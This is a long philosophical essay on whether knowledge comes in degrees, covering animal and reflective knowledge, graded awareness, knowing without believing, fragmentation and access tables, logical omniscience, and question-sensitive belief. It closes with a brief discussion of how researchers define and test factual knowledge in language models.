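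Ernest Sosa divides knowledge into levels. As *Knowing that as knowing how* summarizes them, animal knowledge is the more basic level, and reflective knowledge adds a coherent and comprehensive view of one's own animal knowledge. A small child who sees a hen in the yard can have animal knowledge that it is there. An adult who also understands that her eyes are good and the light is sufficient has reflective knowledge of the same fact. Sosa also sets out conditions for "knowing full well", which goes beyond merely knowing. Silva and Siscoe point out that he gives the phrase a technical meaning, so his use of it is not evidence about ordinary English. Sosa's levels also don't distinguish Jack from the caretaker, since Jack can explain where he got his information.

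*Knowledge Comes in Degrees* (2024) argues more directly. On the traditional analysis, justification is part of knowledge. A person can be more or less justified in believing something, so, the argument goes, the knowledge must also be better or worse. Lai, also a gradualist, rejects this inference in *Epistemic Gradualism's Argument from Components* (2023) because a thing can have graded components without being graded itself. For example, the right to vote may depend on being at least eighteen, and age comes in degrees, but a pensioner is not more entitled to vote than a twenty-year-old.

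Lai thinks gradualists have to deny that there is a sharp boundary between knowing and not knowing. In *Epistemic Gradualism Versus Epistemic Absolutism*, he proposes that the whole dispute should be about this, with absolutists treating knowledge as a "threshold concept" and gradualists treating it as a "spectrum concept". Kavaz illustrates the difference with medical obesity and the colour red. A doctor who uses a fixed cut-off will not diagnose obesity in someone just below it, whereas there is no exact point at which orange becomes red, only better and worse examples of red.

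This version of gradualism is much closer to Schwitzgebel's idea of in-between belief, and it seems to fit slow learning and slow forgetting well. It fits Jack less well, because a spectrum puts cases in a single order, which makes Jack hard to distinguish from Tom, just as counting their successes did.

Lai also answers the argument from grammar. He objects that absolutists have overlooked examples in English and have relied too heavily on English. Kavaz takes from him a Chinese sentence that means, roughly, "I know more than you do that my tooth hurt badly last night," which is natural in Chinese but strained in English. So the comparison seems to be acceptable in at least one language, and a theory of knowledge should not depend on which language a philosopher speaks. However, the sentence does not show that knowledge has degrees. The speaker felt the toothache and the listener has only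 heard about it, so Dutant could say that the sentence compares their evidence.

### Aware to a degree

Silva and Siscoe accept that knowledge does not come in degrees but argue that awareness, a closely related state, does. Their evidence is that "aware that" passes the tests that "know that" fails. Lucy can be slightly, very or fully aware that it is raining. She can be more aware that smoking causes cancer than that sunbathing does. Such phrases are common in newspapers. One writer admitted that she was "only slightly aware" that a man she had known for years wrote musicals.

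They use "awareness" to include facts a person isn't consciously thinking about. Someone who has learned the multiplication tables is aware that six times four is twenty-four even when asleep. They use four people, each related differently to one event, to explain what does vary. A janitor in a supply closet bumps into the wall and makes a noise.

- Noel walks past, sees it happen, and knows that a person caused the noise.
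- Susan sees it too, but does not believe her eyes. Researchers have told her that there was a 65 per cent chance that a pill she took would distort her senses. In fact the study was a hoax and nobody received such a drug.
- Bart hears the bump from the next room. He knows that either a person or falling supplies could have caused it, and has no evidence about which it was.
- Carl lives on the other side of the world and has never heard of the closet.

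Carl is completely unaware that a person caused the noise, and Noel is completely aware of it. Silva and Siscoe place Bart and Susan in between, with Susan more aware than Bart. On their account, how aware someone is of a fact depends on how strong their reasons are for believing it. Those reasons must also be connected to the fact by more than accident. For example, it would be strange for the writer to say she was slightly aware of the man's musicals and then explain that she had once dreamt about them.

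Silva and Siscoe also argue that a person can be aware of something to some degree without being aware of it, just as a damp towel can count as neither wet nor dry. Bart is aware to some degree that a person caused the noise, but he is not aware of it. If he were, he could deduce that falling supplies did not cause it, and would then be aware of something for which he has no evidence. More tentatively, they suggest that a person can also be aware of something without being completely aware of it, and they put Susan in this category.

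They think knowledge requires complete awareness, since it sounds wrong to say that a woman knows that her father arrived safely but is not completely aware that he did. They are tempted to identify knowledge with complete awareness, but they hold back, partly because knowledge may require belief and they do not think awareness does. If knowledge does require complete awareness, that would help explain why "know" does not combine well with words like "slightly". It may apply only at the upper end of a scale, where people lower down fall short of knowledge but are not completely ignorant.

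Graded awareness has some independent support from linguistics. Fleisher (2022), in *Gradability as a Window into the Semantics of Semifactives*, uses it to explain sentences such as "Ava is taller than I realized". But Fleisher denies that verbs like "realize" strictly require what follows them to be true, while Silva and Siscoe treat awareness as awareness of facts, so the two accounts may not describe quite the same state.

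Silva and Siscoe's scale also measures awareness by a person's reasons. Jack has the same reasons whichever question he faces, so on this scale he is equally aware of the fact in both cases. The scale doesn't measure whether someone acts on a fact. One of the newspaper sentences they quote describes consumers who are "completely aware" of how serious climate change is but still wear plastic leggings.

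### The hesitant examinee

Absolutists and most gradualists assume that anyone who knows a fact also believes it. Colin Radford denied this in 1966 with an example about an examination. In Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's (2010) version, Kate has to write down the year Queen Elizabeth I died. She feels that she is guessing, but she correctly writes 1603. She has studied the date, so her answer is no accident. Radford thought that such a person knows the answer without believing it.

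The discussion stopped there for a long time. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a philosophical analysis, and neither side could show what ordinary speakers would say about it. For *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2011), Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wrote five short stories and asked undergraduates whether the person in each knew a certain fact and whether that person believed it. One story was about Kate and another about Ben and the closed bridge. In the others, a professor shows a bias like Juliet's towards student athletes, a woman shaken by a horror film fears that aliens will come out of her tap, and a husband with ample evidence of his wife's affair refuses to admit it to himself. Many students were willing to say that such people knew the fact, but they were less willing to say that they believed it.

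Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain this with the contrast between capacity and tendency that Schwitzgebel applied to Ben. The contrast comes from Ryle. *knowing that p without believing that p*, an online discussion of their paper, quotes him as calling "know" a "capacity verb" and "believe" a "tendency verb". Kate can produce the right date, so she knows it, but she has few of a believer's tendencies, since she would presumably not bet on the date or tell a friend she was sure of it.

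Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, defend the orthodox view that knowledge requires belief by distinguishing two senses of "believe". In one sense, people believe what they are consciously judging to be true. In the other, the dispositional sense, they can believe something without thinking of it, as most people believe that Paris is in France while they are asleep. Rose and Schaffer argue that Kate believes the date in the dispositional sense because the information is still in her mind and available, even though her nerves keep her from feeling sure. When they ran surveys that made it clear they were asking about dispositional belief, the answers fitted the orthodox view.

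Wesley Buckwalter and colleagues instead distinguish a thin sense of "believe" from a thick one. Thin belief is only taking something to be true. Thick belief requires more, such as endorsing the claim or being emotionally committed to it. They propose that knowledge requires only thin belief, and that when people say someone knows but does not believe, they mean thick belief. The prejudiced professor would then have a thin belief that athletes are able but lack the thick one. The distinction is less helpful with Kate, because it is unclear whether a person who thinks she is guessing takes her answer to be true at all.

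*God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies and argues that philosophers should stop treating the link between knowledge and belief as the default. In one new case, a religious fundamentalist who thinks that the Sun goes round the Earth takes an astronomy course and does extremely well. Many people say she knows that the Earth goes round the Sun, but far fewer say she believes it.

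Unlike Kate, who lacks confidence, this student firmly rejects the claim, so it is hard to attribute even a thin belief to her. One could say that she knows only what astronomers teach, much as a reader of detective stories can know where Sherlock Holmes lived. There are also reasons to be cautious about the respondents' answers. Nearly everyone knows about the Earth's orbit, so respondents may be reluctant to say that any educated adult does not, and they might answer differently about an obscure physics formula. Religious belief may also be a special kind of belief. Finally, some versions of the story describe what the student "accepts" or "holds", which comes close to telling respondents what she believes.

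Examinations may also affect how people use the word "know". In everyday talk, knowing the answer to an examination question can mean little more than being able to give it. *Knowledge by Constraint* (Holguín, 2021) takes this worry seriously and uses a more extreme case than Kate's. Peggy and Pete buy answer sheets from a corrupt teaching assistant and memorise them. Just before the examination, the assistant tells them that one of the sheets is for the wrong paper, but he does not know which. Peggy's sheet is for the right paper, and it gives 1989 as the year the Berlin Wall fell. It seems natural for her to think, "One of us knows the answer. I hope it's me." Yet she should be no more than half confident that the answer is 1989. If a thousand students had each bought a different sheet and only hers was right, she could know the answer while giving it a one in a thousand chance of being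 correct.

Holguín replies that people speak the same way outside examinations. Two colleagues, Don and Betty, learn that their boss has given one of them the wrong room number for a meeting. Either could sensibly say, "One of us knows where to go." He concludes that the standards for using "know" shift with the speaker's context (a form of contextualism), and that some contexts require neither confidence nor good evidence. If he is right, some of the respondents who said Kate knew the date may have used the word in this undemanding way.

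The competing explanations all require that the fact has registered in some way in the person's mind, and none requires the person to live by it. They differ over whether registering the fact in this way should be called "belief". Kate can produce the right answer but cannot tell that it is right, whereas Jack is sure of the name once he hears it but cannot always produce it. A survey could find out which of them people are more willing to describe as knowing, but the result would not change what either of them can do.

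### From the use of a word to the state it describes

*Contemporary Ordinary Language Philosophy* separates two steps in arguments of this sort, either of which can go wrong. The first goes from how people use a word to what it means, and the second from its meaning to the nature of the thing it refers to.

People do not always mean exactly what they say about knowledge. Holguín quotes the sentence "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers", which people can say just before adding that bacteria cause most ulcers. Most philosophers treat this as loose speech, and almost none take it to show that people can know falsehoods. According to Kavaz, Turkish speakers commonly tell a mistaken person "you know it wrong", and she takes this as a sign that they do not treat knowledge as strictly yes or no. Read literally, though, the phrase would also mean that a person can know something false. Gradualists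 who rely on such phrases, and philosophers who rely on surveys, need a principled way to decide which uses to take literally. This matters for surveys because Rose and Schaffer found that people answered differently once the question specified a sense of "believe".

The second step is even less secure, because a word can be ungraded when what it describes is graded. Dutant mentions a reply to Stanley by Daniel Halliday, who suggested that contextualists should compare "know" with "tall enough" instead of "tall". A child is either tall enough for a fairground ride or not, and nobody is "very tall enough", yet the answer depends entirely on height, which varies continuously. If "know" works like this, Stanley's tests show only that the word does not take degrees, and the state it describes may still have them. It is also possible that the word takes degrees but the state does not. If Chinese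 speakers say that one person knows a fact more than another, they may be comparing evidence, vividness, or how readily each person uses the fact.

Dretske's comparison of knowledge to pregnancy leaves room for degrees. Pregnancy may be all or nothing, but it also has stages, and a midwife who recorded only "pregnant" would leave out most of what her colleagues needed to know.

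## Access tables: stating what is known for which purpose

Elga and Rayo suggest listing what Jack can do with a fact and when. Their suggestion grew out of a view called fragmentation, which says that one mind holds several bodies of information and that different ones guide it in different contexts. David Lewis proposed this view in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) to make sense of his own mistake about the layout of Princeton.

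### Lewis's street and Stalnaker's belief states

Lewis believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, that the railway ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. These beliefs contradict one another, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. So if we list them together and count him as believing whatever follows, he believed everything, including that Princeton is at the bottom of the sea. Lewis denied this. He wrote that his beliefs had been in overlapping fragments, and that "different fragments came into action in different situations". In one fragment, both the street and the railway ran east–west, and in the other, both ran north–south. The belief that they were parallel belonged to both fragments. Neither fragment contained the contradiction, so he had never believed it. When he put the fragments together, he gave up both pictures and concluded that the street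 and the railway run roughly north-east to south-west.

Frank Ramsey compared belief to a map by which we steer. Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, replaces the map with an atlas. Egan adds that a full description of the person must also include which page guides which behaviour. It isn't enough to say which page is open at a given time. Ron, in an example that Egan adapts from Robert Stalnaker, plays excellent chess but is hopeless at explaining it. He can be winning his own game while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about theirs. A context of use therefore has to specify the task as well as the occasion.

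Stalnaker gave fragmentation a more general form in *Inquiry* (1984). He treats a belief state as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A person in that state believes it is raining if it is raining in every world in the set. Stalnaker holds that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which explains what they do in a different kind of situation. Each of their actions can then make sense given some coherent picture of the world, even if no single picture explains all of them.

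### Jack's table

A hacker with both the phone book and the reverse phone book has no more information than with one of them, but can quickly find a number from a name or a name from a number. Elga and Rayo note that database designers routinely have to choose which searches to make fast, because arranging records for one kind of search often slows others. We can use an access table to describe a memory that, like Jack's, is quick in only one direction.

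Each row of an access table pairs a context of use with a state of mind, which consists of the information available to the person in that context. Jack's table, much shortened, looks like this:

| Context of use | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is named "Beatrice Ogden" |
| Someone gives him an apartment number and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |
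| Other contexts | Whatever is available in each |

We can predict from the top row that Jack will redirect Ogden's letters if he wants to help, and from the row below that he will not greet her by name through her door. The whole table is true of him at once, even while he is thinking about lunch, so we don't have to suppose that he gains a belief when somebody mentions her.

In Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, each row contains credences instead of plain information. This lets them state a rule for choosing:

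> In context *c*, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility, calculated from the credences on row *c*.

Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each outcome is. Suppose someone offers Jack a bet on his own answer that costs 1 and pays 10 if the answer is right. If his credence that it is right is *p*, his expected gain is 10*p* − 1.

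| Context of use | Credence that his answer is right | Expected gain | What Jack should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the name, asked for the apartment | 0.95 | 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 | Take the bet |
| Given the apartment, asked for the name | 0.05 | 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 | Decline it |

Each bet breaks even at a credence of 0.1. If Jack had a single credence that Ogden lives in 23-H and used it for both answers, he would take both bets if it was above 0.1 and decline both if it was below. He would never have a reason to take one and decline the other. For someone whose table has only one row, the rule is the same as in ordinary decision theory.

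The 0.05 in the table is not Jack's confidence that Ogden lives in 23-H. If it were, he would be 0.95 confident that she doesn't, yet he has no tendency to think that she lives elsewhere. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, make the same point about the puzzle of finding a word that ends in "MT". Someone who can't think of "dreamt" is not confident that there is no such word.

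Elga and Rayo agree, and deny that any single row determines a person's confidence. If a high number on some row were enough, the struggling solver would be confident both that "dreamt" is a word and that it is not. He would lack confidence in the spelling of a word he uses in essays if confidence required a high number on every row. They attribute a set of beliefs to someone only if the behaviour we would expect from those beliefs is close enough to what the whole table predicts. Jack would also find it hard to act on the strange 0.95, because anyone who offered him a bet that Beatrice Ogden does not live in 23-H would have to mention her name, and then he would remember.

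Philosophers also use several credence functions at once to represent a person whose confidence has no exact value. Pillin (2026), in *Fragmented justification*, compares this model with fragmentation and finds the mathematics strikingly similar. But an access table assigns each credence function to its own context, whereas someone vaguely confident of rain may be equally vague in every context.

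A person can follow the rule and still make a bad choice. *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (Egan 2021) gives the example of a parent who has promised to collect the children from school. The promise is not available to him while he works, so by the credences on his current row, his best option is to carry on working. We would still criticise him, because he ought to have had the promise in mind. The rule covers how people use the information they bring to a decision, and we need a further standard for which information they should have brought. Jack's lapse is less blameworthy, and since he can't recall the name, it is sensible of him to keep his money.

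### Whether a table explains anything

The most common complaint about access tables is that they are too easy to construct. A table for Jack could have one row for being asked at noon by a man in a hat and another for being asked a minute later by a woman with a dog, and we could fill in each row with whatever would make his behaviour sensible. We could do this for any behaviour, so the table would explain nothing. Elga and Rayo cite versions of this worry from Aaron Norby and from Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum.

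They reply that a good table's contexts should be fine enough to cover as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to describe them systematically. They leave open whether each person has one correct table or whether tables are models that we should judge by their usefulness.

This rules out the table with the hat and the dog, but it doesn't determine exactly where to stop dividing contexts. The top row of Jack's table covers any occasion on which he hears a name and needs the apartment, such as a stray letter, a delivery form or a visitor's question. Someone who has seen him redirect one letter can use the row to predict the other cases, and those predictions could be wrong. If he managed with letters but failed with parcels, we would have to divide the row. If we had to keep dividing rows, the table would no longer help us predict anything.

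Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, takes the objection further by asking what it means for a fragment to be active. A fragmentationist may propose the law that if you believe something, you will act as if it were true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But Norby says the only account of a fragment's being active is that it guides what you do. The law then amounts to saying that when you are disposed to act as if something is true, you are disposed to act as if it is true. We could replace "active" with the conditions under which people retrieve a memory. They are more likely to retrieve it if, for example, they have recalled it recently or get a cue, such as the letters "Sal" for the fact that Salem is the capital of Oregon. Norby thinks this would give us a useful generalisation that doesn't need to mention fragments.

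He also doubts that fragments match any real divisions in the mind. Psychologists have evidence that people store facts about animals in a different system from facts about tools. But a picture of an octopus may remind someone of what she knows about octopuses and not of what she knows about spiders. If her beliefs about the two conflict, a fragmentationist has to put them in different fragments, even though they may be in the same memory system.

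These are good reasons not to treat fragments as parts of the mind. But Elga and Rayo deny that their rows correspond to such parts, and a completed table is not trivial. Jack can get from the name to the number but not back, and this could easily have been false. Norby is right that the table does not supply this information. Somebody has to find it out by watching Jack or studying memory, and the table then records it.

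Norby also has an objection about belief itself. Suppose a friend tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth is not gold, but you talk as if it were. If believing something only meant acting as if it were true in some context, you would believe that the tooth is gold. Elga and Rayo avoid this result because they require more for belief than availability on a single row. A person must have a sufficient portion of the dispositions that people associate with the belief, though they do not say how large a portion. A table shows where someone can use a piece of information, but to decide whether he knows it, we still have to ask whether it is true and what grounds he has for it.

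Elga and Rayo say that a table explains Jack's behaviour in the sense that it identifies a pattern and shows that particular actions fit it. They compare this with ordinary decision theory, in which we can explain a bet by a person's credences without knowing how the brain produces them. This neutrality about the brain lets us compare very different minds. In a bar full of drinkers from different alien species, for example, we might want to say that two of them have the same information available for the same purpose, even though their brains have nothing in common. Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, similarly argues that storing beliefs in different parts of the brain is not enough for fragmentation, because the division also has to show up in what the person does.

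But this explanation is limited. We could not tell from the table alone whether Jack would improve by practising the name with the number in front of him.

Fragmentation has also helped with the problem of old evidence. Many philosophers of science hold that evidence supports a theory if learning the evidence would make the theory more probable. Physicists were already certain that Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's predictions when Einstein explained it with general relativity, so the orbit could not make his theory more probable. Yet it was among the best evidence for the theory. Will Fleisher, in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, proposes applying the test to one compartment of a scientist's beliefs instead of to all of them together. Greco, in *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, similarly treats evidence as available for some tasks and not for others, to explain how people should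 respond to signs that they have reasoned badly. These uses are some reason to think that fragmentation does more than redescribe cases like Jack's.

### Logical omniscience

Logical omniscience, the unrealistic assumption that people know everything that follows from what they know, gave Lewis and Stalnaker another reason to divide the mind. The assumption is hard to avoid on Stalnaker's account of a belief state. If one claim is true in every world in the set, so is any claim that is true wherever the first one is. So anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic also believes every theorem, however long the proof.

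Ordinary decision theory has the same consequence, and Elga and Rayo show that it can lead to strange advice. Professor Moriarty has given Watson a logic problem that takes experts hours, and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. With seconds left, Watson could look at a note within reach where Moriarty has written the answer. He obviously should. But according to the standard theory, a rational person gives every logical truth a credence of 1, so Watson is already certain of the answer and would waste effort by looking.

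One could simply drop the requirement that credences be coherent, but this allows too much. It would be irrational for Watson to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo want people to get the obvious steps right without having to get everything right. With a single set of credences, they cannot have this. Suppose that the sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on form a proof, in which each obviously follows from the one before. If Watson's credence *q* never falls at an obvious step, then

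> *q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(A₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(Aₙ).

He is then at least as confident of the last line as of the first, even if the proof has a thousand lines and he has never seen it.

Their solution is to spread the obvious steps over many rows. In each context, Watson has to be coherent only about the sentences he is attending to, which they call salient. They state this as a condition of local coherence. Let P[A] be the probability, on the row for a given context, that the sentence A is true. For any sentences A and B that are salient in that context:

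- P[not A] = 1 − P[A]
- P[A or B] = P[A] + P[B] − P[A and B]
- P[A and B] is no greater than P[A] and no greater than P[B].

One chosen logical truth must also always have probability 1. A table is locally coherent if every row meets these conditions. Watson may have "it is windy and rainy" in mind as a single unit without attending to "it is rainy" separately. He can then be less confident that it is rainy than that it is windy and rainy, which he could not be once he was attending to both sentences.

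The probabilities on each row still obey the ordinary laws of probability. Watson can be unsure of a logical truth because the probabilities concern whether a *sentence* is true, and in some possible worlds words such as "and" have different meanings. Here Elga and Rayo follow Stalnaker, who thought that ignorance of logic and mathematics is really ignorance about which sentences express truths.

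Local coherence is still a strict requirement, as an example from Sinan Dogramaci shows. A poker player about to be dealt a card is thinking only of the sentences "it is an ace" and "it is a heart". She gives them probabilities of 4/52 and 13/52, and the ace of hearts 1/52. Local coherence then requires her to give exactly 16/52 to "it is an ace or a heart", though few people would call her irrational for being slightly off. Elga and Rayo accept that their condition is a simplification and that no short formula will capture what is obvious to real people.

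They also use the tables to model thinking. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. Writing S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

> ((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

At a glance, Watson thinks the sentence might well be true. If his credence is 0.2, the bet has an expected gain of £15. But he can also choose to think, and the rule applies to this option as well. He attends to the first bracket and sees that it is true exactly when it is sunny. Later he sees that the last bracket is true exactly when it is windy, and that the middle part denies that it is both sunny and windy. Each time he attends to a part, he gains logical information, and every row of his table changes to include it. By the end, his credence in the sentence is 0 and the bet has an expected loss of £5, so he declines.

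Egan objects that requiring every row to change is very demanding. We need only the row Watson is on to explain why he declines the bet. Someone who solves the "MT" puzzle today may well fail it next year, but this part of Elga and Rayo's theory, which they call a toy model, does not allow for forgetting. Egan suggests that we might instead give people more credit the more widely an insight spreads through their table. This seems more realistic, and it lets us say that someone has learned something even if he cannot yet use it everywhere.

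### Omniscience within a single row

Bjerring and Tang argue that fragmentation does not solve the problem of logical omniscience, because the problem returns inside each fragment. Suppose that, within one fragment, a first-year logic student knows some premises and a general rule, such as that if "A" and "if A, then B" are both true, then "B" is true. The premises and the rule then hold in every possible world in that fragment. Whatever follows from them by one use of the rule is also true in all those worlds, as is whatever follows by further uses. On this account, she therefore knows every theorem that anyone could derive from those premises with that rule.

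A fragmentationist could say that Bjerring and Tang's student never holds the premises and the rule in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang reply that minds would then be so divided that we could not count on anyone to draw even the simplest conclusion. Or the student might know the rule in general but fail to recognise some instances of it. This happens with complicated formulas, usually because people have not grasped a formula's structure, but the student understands the sentences she is using.

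Elga and Rayo could also reply that the later conclusions are not salient. Suppose a person is attending to the sentences S₁ and S₂ and to the rule that lets us join two truths with "and". She has to accept "S₁ and S₂", but Elga and Rayo can say that she doesn't have to accept "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)", because she isn't attending to that sentence. Bjerring and Tang find this puzzling, since she already has all the sentence's parts in mind.

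A more natural answer might be that knowing a rule is being ready to apply it to cases as they come up, and that each application takes a moment and changes what the person is attending to. Bjerring and Tang consider a similar suggestion and reply that a student can surely also know the rule as a general truth. They seem to be right, so the objection is serious for anyone who fills the rows with sets of possible worlds. But the tables do not require such sets. In their earlier paper, Elga and Rayo leave open the possibility of describing each row with finer-grained propositions, which can differ even when true in exactly the same worlds. A row could then include premises without everything that follows from them. We would need some other account of why people get the easy steps right, but Jack's table would stay the same.

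### Limits on processing

Some failures to use information do not seem to involve knowledge being divided into fragments. The philosopher Zeynep Soysal points out that a chess player can have all the rules and the whole position in mind for the single task of winning the game. If the player still misses a winning move, it seems ad hoc to say that part of what the player knows was in another fragment.

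*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops this into a rival theory, on which all such limits come from the way a mind processes its representations. It begins with a simple machine of Stalnaker's that receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together, these facts determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine cannot respond to that because nothing in it combines them. Adding a component C that compares the outputs of A and B solves this problem. However, the larger machine gives the same output for two even numbers as for two odd ones, so it cannot respond to whether the first number is even, although A registers this. The article argues that the larger machine is not in a fragmented state of belief, because a fragmented machine would act on the information about the first number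 in some context, and this one never does.

The article then describes a machine that tests whether one formula follows from another. It transforms the first formula step by step according to a rule, and stops when its time runs out. It may have time to get from formula A to formula B in one run, and from B to C in another, but not from A to C in a single run. Nothing in the machine is divided, and it is the kind of limited reasoner that Bjerring and Tang say fragmentation cannot describe.

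The article even disputes Lewis's own case. One fragment of his beliefs had the street running east–west and the railway running parallel to it. In that fragment, Lewis must also have believed that the railway did not run north–south, since that follows, yet he might never have been disposed to say so or act on it. On the rival account, he had the information he needed to draw this conclusion but had not yet worked it out. This is plausible if he simply never thought about it. But if he regularly pointed north along the tracks when on the train and at right angles to the street when walking, as in Egan's version, then he really was relying on two pictures, and slow reasoning would not explain why each was so consistent.

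The processing account is more convincing than fragmentation for the chess player and the logic student. It may also be right about Jack, since getting from a number to a name could take a search that his memory performs badly. But the article does not describe how human memory does this, and acknowledges that doing so would require evidence from psychology.

It also defines access in a way that Elga and Rayo could accept. A system has access to some information in a given condition, for the purpose of producing a given behaviour, if it is disposed in that condition to make the behaviour depend on the information. We could use this definition to fill in an access table. Both sides therefore agree that we have to say what the information is available for. They disagree about whether each row should contain a complete and coherent picture of the world, and the processing account is more convincing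 on this point.

### Belief relative to questions

Yalcin and Daniel Hoek instead divide a person's beliefs by the questions they answer. On their view, a person may believe something as an answer to one question but not as an answer to another. Jovićević's *A Semantics for Weak, Question-Sensitive Belief* defines a question in this sense as a division of a set of possible worlds into groups that do not overlap, leave no world out, and each contain at least one world. Each group is one complete answer.

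"Who lives in 23-H?" sorts the worlds by the name of the tenant, with one group for Ogden and another for Smith, for example. "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" sorts the same worlds by her address. If each tenant has one apartment and each apartment has one tenant, the worlds in which she lives in 23-H form a complete answer to both questions. The questions are still different because their other answers differ, so we can say that Jack believes this answer to the question about her address but not to the question about the apartment. This is very close to his access table, and it gives a principled reason for including the rows in that table and not adding one for a man in a hat.

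Dividing belief by questions also helps with logical omniscience. Someone may fail to believe a consequence of what he believes because it answers a question that he does not consider or cannot yet distinguish from others. In Hoek's version, a person's belief state is a "web" of questions and their answers. But *Idle Questions* (Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal 2024) argues that Hoek's account runs into very similar problems of omniscience. Such a problem can arise if questions are only ways of sorting possible worlds. "Did the shop sell 391 tiles?" and "Did the shop sell 17 × 23 tiles?" sort the worlds in the same way, so they count as one question, even though a shopkeeper who can answer the first at once may have to calculate before answering the second.

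Kipper and colleagues also argue that Hoek links belief to action too rigidly. People do not always act on a belief even when it answers the question in front of them. Ben had to decide which way to go to work and had read an email that settled it, but on two mornings he still drove towards the closed bridge.

A list of questions may also be too narrow to capture some differences in access. To turn a bicycle right, a rider usually starts by steering left. Elga and Rayo observe that competent cyclists use this information whenever they turn, but that most would say the opposite if asked. The question of which way to move the handlebars first is the same in both contexts, but the cyclist answers it by riding in one and by speaking in the other. Similarly, a brain-damaged patient known as D.F. could post a card through a slot but could not report the slot's angle. If each question specified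 the kind of response, the spoken and physical responses would answer different questions. The list would then be an access table, with a row for saying which way to steer and another for steering.

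## How to measure how widely a fact is known

If Jack knows to some degree who lives in 23-H, the degree depends on the range of contexts in which he can use the fact, not on his confidence or his evidence. We can call this range the width of his access.

Schwitzgebel compares having a belief to having a personality trait. In a blog post, *how in between cases of belief differ* (2015), he observes that most people are extraverted in some kinds of context and not in others, and that this is fine. But something has gone wrong with a person who treats Earth as the third planet from the Sun on some days and as the fourth on others. He suggests that beliefs are valuable partly because they stay stable until new evidence arrives and guide behaviour in the meantime, which a badly splintered belief fails to do, though he had not decided whether this answer was enough. If he is right, width matters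 for knowledge in a way it doesn't for extraversion, because people want to know a fact so they can use it when it is relevant.

Width tells us how far someone's knowledge extends only if the information is true and the person has good enough grounds for it.

### From a pattern to a verdict

We could still try to reduce a person's pattern of access to a yes-or-no answer about whether he knows a fact. We might count him as knowing it if he can use it in at least one context, only if he can use it in every context, or if he has enough of the dispositions that people associate with knowing it.

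Lewis tentatively adopted the one-context rule in *Elusive Knowledge* (1996). He held that a person knows something if their evidence rules out every possibility of error except those that the people discussing the matter are properly ignoring. Mentioning a deceiving demon can therefore destroy knowledge, because people are then no longer ignoring that possibility. Lewis imagines two epistemologists who discuss such possibilities while walking through the bush. On this account, they should no longer know where they are, yet they obviously do. He explains that the compartment of the mind in charge of philosophical talk has lost this knowledge, while the one in charge of navigation has kept it. He calls what the whole person knows "not an altogether felicitous question", but if an answer is needed, he would say that the person knows whatever any one compartment knows.

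Applied to contexts of use, this rule implies that Jack knows who lives in 23-H, because he can redirect a letter. Tom and the caretaker also know. Elga and Rayo call the corresponding rule for belief tempting but do not endorse it, and the rule seems too generous in some cases. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes Ellen, a student of Spanish who correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when she talks about a male anarchist, but agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. By the one-context rule, she knows that "anarquista" can be masculine even while she sincerely asserts something that rules it out.

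Spectre (2018) points out in *Compartmentalized Knowledge* that the rule also creates a problem for Lewis's own theory. If one of the epistemologists knows that he is walking through the bush, his navigating compartment also knows that he has legs, and so that he is not a legless brain in a vat. By the one-context rule, he then knows this even while he is discussing brains in vats. But Lewis had said that attending to such a possibility destroys the knowledge that it is false. This is a good objection to Lewis's combination of views, though someone who rejects his account of scepticism could keep the rule.

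Spectre also considers requiring a person to know something in all compartments, in most of them, or in a relevant one. The choice affects whether someone who knows two facts also knows their conjunction. Suppose a person's mind has three compartments, each of which combines the facts it contains. One fact is in compartments 1 and 2, and another is in 2 and 3. Under the one-context rule, the person knows both facts and their conjunction, because compartment 2 contains both facts. If knowledge requires a majority of compartments, the person knows each fact but not the conjunction. If it requires every compartment, the person knows neither fact.

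Neither Jack nor Tom knows who lives in 23-H by the every-context rule, and the caretaker would not know either if we counted being half asleep as a context. The two rules can give very different answers, as Schwitzgebel's account of forgetting an old telephone number shows. He could recite the number easily shortly after he left Berkeley. Later it took more effort and sometimes wouldn't come, and when he wrote the paper he needed a prompt. He thought he might later be able to pick it out only in a forced-choice test. He stopped knowing the number by the every-context rule the first time it failed to come, but by the one-context rule he would still know it when he could pick it out in such a test and no longer dial it.

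Researchers who study language models disagree in a similar way. A common test credits a model with a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ___". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can pass with one wording even if it would answer "Hamburg" to another. The paper contrasts this test with a definition based on the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's work that also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the fact and nothing that conflicts with it.

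Fierro and colleagues tested these definitions on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. By the strict definition, the model doesn't know the fact. A looser definition, based on J. L. Austin's work, only requires the model to be right about most of the relevant consequences, and by that definition the researchers conclude from the same answers that it does know the fact.

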